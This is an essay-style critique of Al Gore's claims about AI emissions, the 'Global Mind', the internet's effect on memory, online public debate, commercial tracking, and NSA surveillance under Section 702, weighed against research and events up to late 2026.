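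In September the Financial Times interviewed Gore for an article headlined *Al Gore downplays AI threats and touts its climate potential*. The headline is broader than his remarks in the passages posted by the climate writer Ketan Joshi (2026), which are about emissions, not lost jobs or machines escaping control. Gore said that all AI data centers together produced "only a fraction" of the emissions from the world's uncovered landfills, and that AI offered a great opportunity to speed up the move to renewable energy. The newspaper noted that Generation Investment Management, the firm Gore co-founded, held stakes in Microsoft and several other companies with an interest in AI.

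Joshi agrees with Gore on many things but thought he was "profoundly wrong" here. Landfills are a poor yardstick because they emit so much methane, perhaps equivalent to as much as a billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. Only three countries' power grids emit more. Joshi added that if companies built all the gas plants they had planned for data centers, the plants would emit as much as the entire British economy. Many planned plants never get built, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Still, Gore was comparing current emissions, and the worry is about growth.

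Gore had cited research from the London School of Economics, led by Nicholas Stern, which found that AI could save more emissions in power, food and transport than all of AI produces. Joshi's other, more damaging objection is that such claims mix two technologies. The savings come mostly from small, specialized programs, such as those that help balance a power grid, while the new data centers mostly serve chatbots and other generative AI. If so, the world could have most of the savings without most of the data centers. Stern has also warned that the commercial incentives to use AI to cut emissions may be weak without active public policy.

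Gore did bring up jobs in an Associated Press interview that September, praising "clean, cheap, job-producing alternatives" to fossil fuels (Borenstein 2026, *Former VP Al Gore*). Solar panels and wind turbines need people to install and maintain them, so clean energy would create some of the work that Gore once feared machines would take.

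## The Global Mind: hopes for the network, warnings about surveillance, and the record since

Gore hoped the network would revive democratic argument, but it also records what people read, say and buy. In 2013 he was already warning about the companies and governments that collect those records.

### From Hawthorne to Teilhard de Chardin

Gore quotes the description of the globe as "a vast brain" as if it were Hawthorne's own view, but the line is spoken by Clifford Pyncheon, a character in *The House of the Seven Gables*. Clifford is a fragile man who has just fled his home and is talking wildly to a stranger on a train. The stranger likes the telegraph too, as long as speculators don't take it over, and thinks it especially good for catching bank robbers and murderers. Clifford dislikes that use. The whole scene suits Gore's chapter better than the line he quotes, because it includes the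 telegraph's commercial and police uses as well as the hopes for it.

H. G. Wells's "world brain" of the 1930s was a more practical idea. Wells wanted a permanent world encyclopedia that specialists would keep up to date and anyone could consult, probably on microfilm. Gore writes that this metaphor "is now a reality" and points to Wikipedia and the estimated one trillion pages searchable with Google. Wikipedia comes close to what Wells wanted, but he also wanted someone to sort, summarize and compare the world's knowledge, and nobody does that for a trillion web pages.

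"Global Mind" is probably not Teilhard de Chardin's phrase, although "planetization", which Gore also quotes, is. Teilhard, a French Jesuit and paleontologist, wrote in French, and his own word for the layer of human thought around the Earth was "noosphere", from the Greek for mind. He was using it by the 1920s, although Gore dates the idea to the 1950s. Teilhard believed that human thought was converging on a final union with God, while Gore's Global Mind consists of people, servers and smartphones. Gore concedes that the current network may not match Teilhard's "expansive meaning".

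### Memory and the network

Gore attributes the idea that the network itself thinks to "some technologists" and adapts Descartes to express it ("It thinks; therefore it is"), but he doesn't develop the idea. The programs connected to the network have become far more capable since 2013, but their abilities don't make the network itself a mind.

Gore is much firmer about a claim that psychologists can test, which is that people keep part of their memory in their devices. "This is not a metaphor", he writes, but "a literal reallocation of mental energy".

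Gore's evidence matches the second of four experiments in Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011). Participants read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. The researchers also asked half of each group to try to remember the statements. People who expected the computer to erase the statements later recalled more of them, and being asked to remember made no significant difference.

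Gore writes that participants expected to find the facts on the internet, when in fact they expected to find them in a computer file. As The Hechinger Report points out, the researchers did not study how people use Google. The result might also apply to a paper notebook.

The best-known failure to replicate the paper concerns its first experiment, which tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet and has little to do with Gore's claim. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the color of words on a screen. If hard questions had made them think of the internet, a word like "Google" should have distracted them and slowed their responses. In 2018 a large team repeated this experiment along with 20 other social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, records that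 the team found no significant effect (p = 0.45 with all the data pooled).

Betsy Sparrow objected that the team had shown each word too many times and had changed a memory task that was supposed to keep participants busy. In *No conclusive evidence*, Hesselmann (2020) fixed both problems, replaced dated words such as "Altavista", and tested 117 people in Germany. The final data from 89 of them were five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. The effect probably doesn't exist, but people could still make less effort to remember what a computer will keep.

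The memory result has a more mixed record. According to The Hechinger Report, researchers at a 2018 psychology conference described repeated failures to find that people remember deleted information better than saved information. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found a likely reason. They repeated the comparison after a practice round that showed some participants that saving worked and others that it didn't. The effect appeared only in people who had seen saving work, which makes sense because people don't rely on storage they have seen fail.

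Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect. That average is hard to interpret because they mixed memory tests with brain measurements and ratings of people's confidence in their own intelligence. They also left out unpublished studies, and failed replications often go unpublished. One effect they included was 4.38 standard deviations, although psychologists usually consider 0.8 large.

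The most relevant evidence comes from five experiments in a 2021 paper, *Information without knowledge*, which The Hechinger Report describes. Some participants used Google to find a page, and others received the same text directly. The searchers learned less but were at least as confident that they had learned the material.

"Reallocation" also implies that the effort people save goes to something else. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) gives this some support, confirming an earlier finding that people learn new material better after saving the old. But *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) found no consistent benefit of this kind in seven experiments with 892 students. Students who took screenshots of artworks remembered them less well than works they had only looked at, and did not do reliably better at anything else. Most of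 these experiments did not ask students to memorize the art, so there may have been little effort to redirect. Gore was probably right that people remember less of what they trust a device to keep, but "reallocation" is the wrong word if the saved effort is not used for anything else.

### Public squares

In his conclusion, which Salon reprinted, Gore's first priority is to build "vibrant and open 'public squares' on the Internet" where people can discuss hard choices. His model is the age of print, when, he says, individuals could enter the public debate and facts counted for more. He uses the 2012 presidential election to illustrate television's effect on public debate. Drought covered more than 65 percent of the United States that year, but no journalist asked about climate change in any of the campaign debates.

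Gore thought that even an open network's public squares would need protection from elites and special interests. He admitted that nobody had found a business model that paid for investigative journalism online, but he hoped faster connections and better video would soon lead to one. Connections did get faster, but Google and Facebook took much of the advertising money.

Coyle, who liked most of Gore's proposals, found this one hard to believe. "Surely this is someone who hasn't been on Twitter lately?" she wrote in February 2013. She wondered how people who live on "internet time" could think about the next 10,000 years, the timescale of Gore's argument about carbon dioxide. Gore was on Twitter, but he used it that June to state a reasonable opinion rather than to deliberate, calling secret blanket surveillance "obscenely outrageous".

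Experiments since then support Coyle's doubts, though not the view that social media caused all the trouble. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Those people became less polarized on political issues but knew less about the news. During the 2020 campaign, researchers working with Facebook's parent company, Meta, gave some users a chronological feed instead of one ranked by an algorithm. After three months, these users were no less polarized. They had seen fewer uncivil posts on Facebook but more posts from untrustworthy sources.

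AI adds a problem that Gore did not foresee. He assumed that when publishing became cheap, individuals would do most of it. A chatbot can now argue with thousands of people at once for very little money. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported an experiment in which chatbots discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

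AI can also help people agree. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built a system that reads the opinions of a small group, drafts a statement the whole group might accept, and revises it using the members' criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward. In Taiwan, officials used a program called Polis to help work out rules for Uber. People could vote on one another's statements but could not reply to them, which made quarrels less likely.

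These projects come much closer to Gore's public squares than Twitter did, and they work partly because they restrict what people can do. They are also tiny next to the commercial networks, and governments can usually ignore the results.

### The stalker economy

In a talk at the University of California, San Diego, in February 2013, Gore said that looking up a word on Dictionary.com would put 234 cookies on a person's device. Cookies are small text files, though Kirstie Yu, who covered the talk for a campus journal, called them small computer programs. A website stores a cookie in the browser, which sends it back on later visits. An advertising company whose ads appear on thousands of sites can read its own cookie on all of them and so record which of those sites a person visits.

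The figure of 234 appears to come from a 2010 Wall Street Journal test of 50 popular websites. Gore's example, Dictionary.com, installed the most tracking files of any site tested. The average was about 64, and the practice was nearly universal.

According to Dice, Gore said at SXSW that the popularity of Snapchat, whose messages disappear, showed that people were reaching a "gag point" with surveillance. NBC Bay Area quoted him more fully, and his wording was more cautious: "The stalker economy, I hope, is causing people to reach a gag point". Snapchat was an unlucky example, because in 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that the company had misled users about whether messages really disappeared and how much data it collected.

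That November, the security expert Bruce Schneier borrowed Gore's phrase "stalker economy" but, unlike Gore, expected it to last. In *"Stalker Economy" Here to Stay*, Schneier (2013) argued that people like free services and underestimate what they give up for them, that companies keep users from thinking about privacy, and that it is hard to leave a network that all one's friends use. He also pointed out that companies did not have to obey "Do Not Track", a browser setting for asking sites not to follow the user. He thought only regulation, together with customers who paid for services, would change this.

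Schneier was closer to the truth. Facebook's revenue, nearly all of it from advertising, rose from about $8 billion in 2013 to more than $160 billion in 2024. But people do refuse tracking when refusing is easy. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and most users refuse. Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Gore was still on Apple's board when the company introduced the change.

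Browsers changed less consistently. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox began blocking most tracking cookies automatically. Google promised in 2020 to remove them from Chrome, the most popular browser, but dropped the plan in 2024. Google, unlike Apple, makes most of its money from advertising, which probably explains much of the difference.

Gore asked for new legal protections, and Europe went furthest in adopting them. Yu praised a 2009 European directive that required websites to get consent before installing cookies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers all kinds of personal data. Companies need a legal ground, such as consent, to use this data, and regulators can fine violators up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue. Many Europeans routinely accept consent notices, so the law has not ended tracking. The US Congress considered broad privacy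 bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither. About 20 states have their own laws, starting with California's in 2018.

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is the fullest account of the business that Gore named. Gore sees the harm mainly in the files on people that companies compile without real consent. Zuboff, a Harvard professor, argues that these files are only raw material. Companies use some of the data to improve their services and turn the rest into predictions of what people will do, which they sell to advertisers. Because a prediction is worth more if it comes true, companies also have a reason to steer behavior. If Zuboff is right, a law that gives people access to their files would not solve the problem. Her critics reply that online ads are much worse at changing minds than the companies selling them suggest.

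### The Utah data center

Gore warns about the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. In a passage that Kakutani quoted, he writes that the agency's new $2 billion center in Utah would be able to monitor every phone call, email, text message and Google search "sent to or from any American citizen", and that the agency would store them all "in perpetuity for data mining".

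The likely source is a 2012 *Wired* article by James Bamford. Bamford wrote that the center would intercept and store "vast swaths of the world's communications", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Never Really Ended Creepy "Total Information Awareness" Program*, whereas Gore wrote that it would intercept and store everything.

On 12 March 2013, three days after Gore repeated the warning at SXSW, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and added, "Not wittingly." In June, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, gave journalists classified documents that proved the answer false.

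One of the first was a secret court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records every day. A call record contains the two phone numbers, the time and the length of the call, but not what anyone said. It can still reveal something private, such as a call to a suicide hotline at two in the morning. In 2014, though, officials said the agency was getting less than 30 percent of American call records, partly because it had trouble taking in records from cell phones.

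The NSA collected the content of communications mostly under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains that this provision lets the government target foreigners outside the United States without a warrant and compels American companies to help. When an American writes to one of these targets, the agency gets that message too. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, says this happens "routinely". This is still far less than collecting every American's messages.

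Other documents showed that the agency gathered email and messaging contact lists from millions of internet users worldwide, as Schneier (2013) noted in *The Trajectories of Government and Corporate Surveillance*. It also recorded nearly every cell phone call in the Bahamas, but kept the recordings for only about 30 days. The Nation's *Surveillance Blowback* concluded that the NSA had a system that "could" secretly monitor the private communications of almost every American. That is plausible as a statement about technical capacity, and so is the first half of Gore's claim. But the documents don't show that the agency stored the content of all Americans' communications, let alone kept it forever.

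The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, judged the collection of call records much more harshly than the collection of content. In January 2014 it found that the call records program had no adequate legal basis, and it could not identify a single case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In July it judged Section 702, which authorizes the collection of content, valuable and largely lawful, although it thought some parts came close to violating the Constitution.

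### Whether surveillance was reined in

In a lecture in Montreal in November 2013, Gore said that Snowden had revealed evidence of apparent crimes against the Constitution. He also thought the surveillance was ineffective, and compared it to searching for a needle while adding hay to the stack. But he was optimistic, and said, "I think you will see a reining in," according to Common Dreams (2013).

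He was proved right about call records within two years, when the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended the NSA's bulk collection of them. Phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed a court order to get those connected to a particular person, account or device. The new system worked badly, and the NSA shut it down in 2019.

The Section 702 surveillance program has survived, even though the law authorizing it has expired. Congress renewed the law in 2018 and again in 2024, when it made 56 changes whose effect supporters and critics still dispute, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026). It then let the law lapse at the end of 12 June 2026. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) blamed Republican leaders, who had refused to allow votes on reforms.

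Collection continued because a special court approves the program for a year at a time. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the agencies may continue until the current approval runs out. Sledge (2026) gives that date as 17 March 2027 in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. The government has a strong reason to want the law back, since it says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the program (Michigan Public, 2026).

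The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications. Wyden, who had put the question to Clapper 13 years earlier, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. But the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress began. As of 18 November, nobody had settled whether the renewal would go into the annual defense bill.

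Gore had also complained at SXSW that the Supreme Court "just ruled you can't sue", referring to a case about Section 702. The court held that the journalists, lawyers and human rights groups who sued could not show the government had intercepted their messages, which was hard to prove because the program was secret.

Under a warrant rule for Section 702, the agencies could still get information about Americans by buying it. Schneier wrote in 2013 that the NSA had obtained a copy of what companies were already collecting rather than building its system from scratch. In 2023 the US government released an internal report confirming that intelligence agencies buy large amounts of commercial data, some of it about Americans. Much of that data comes from the stalker economy.
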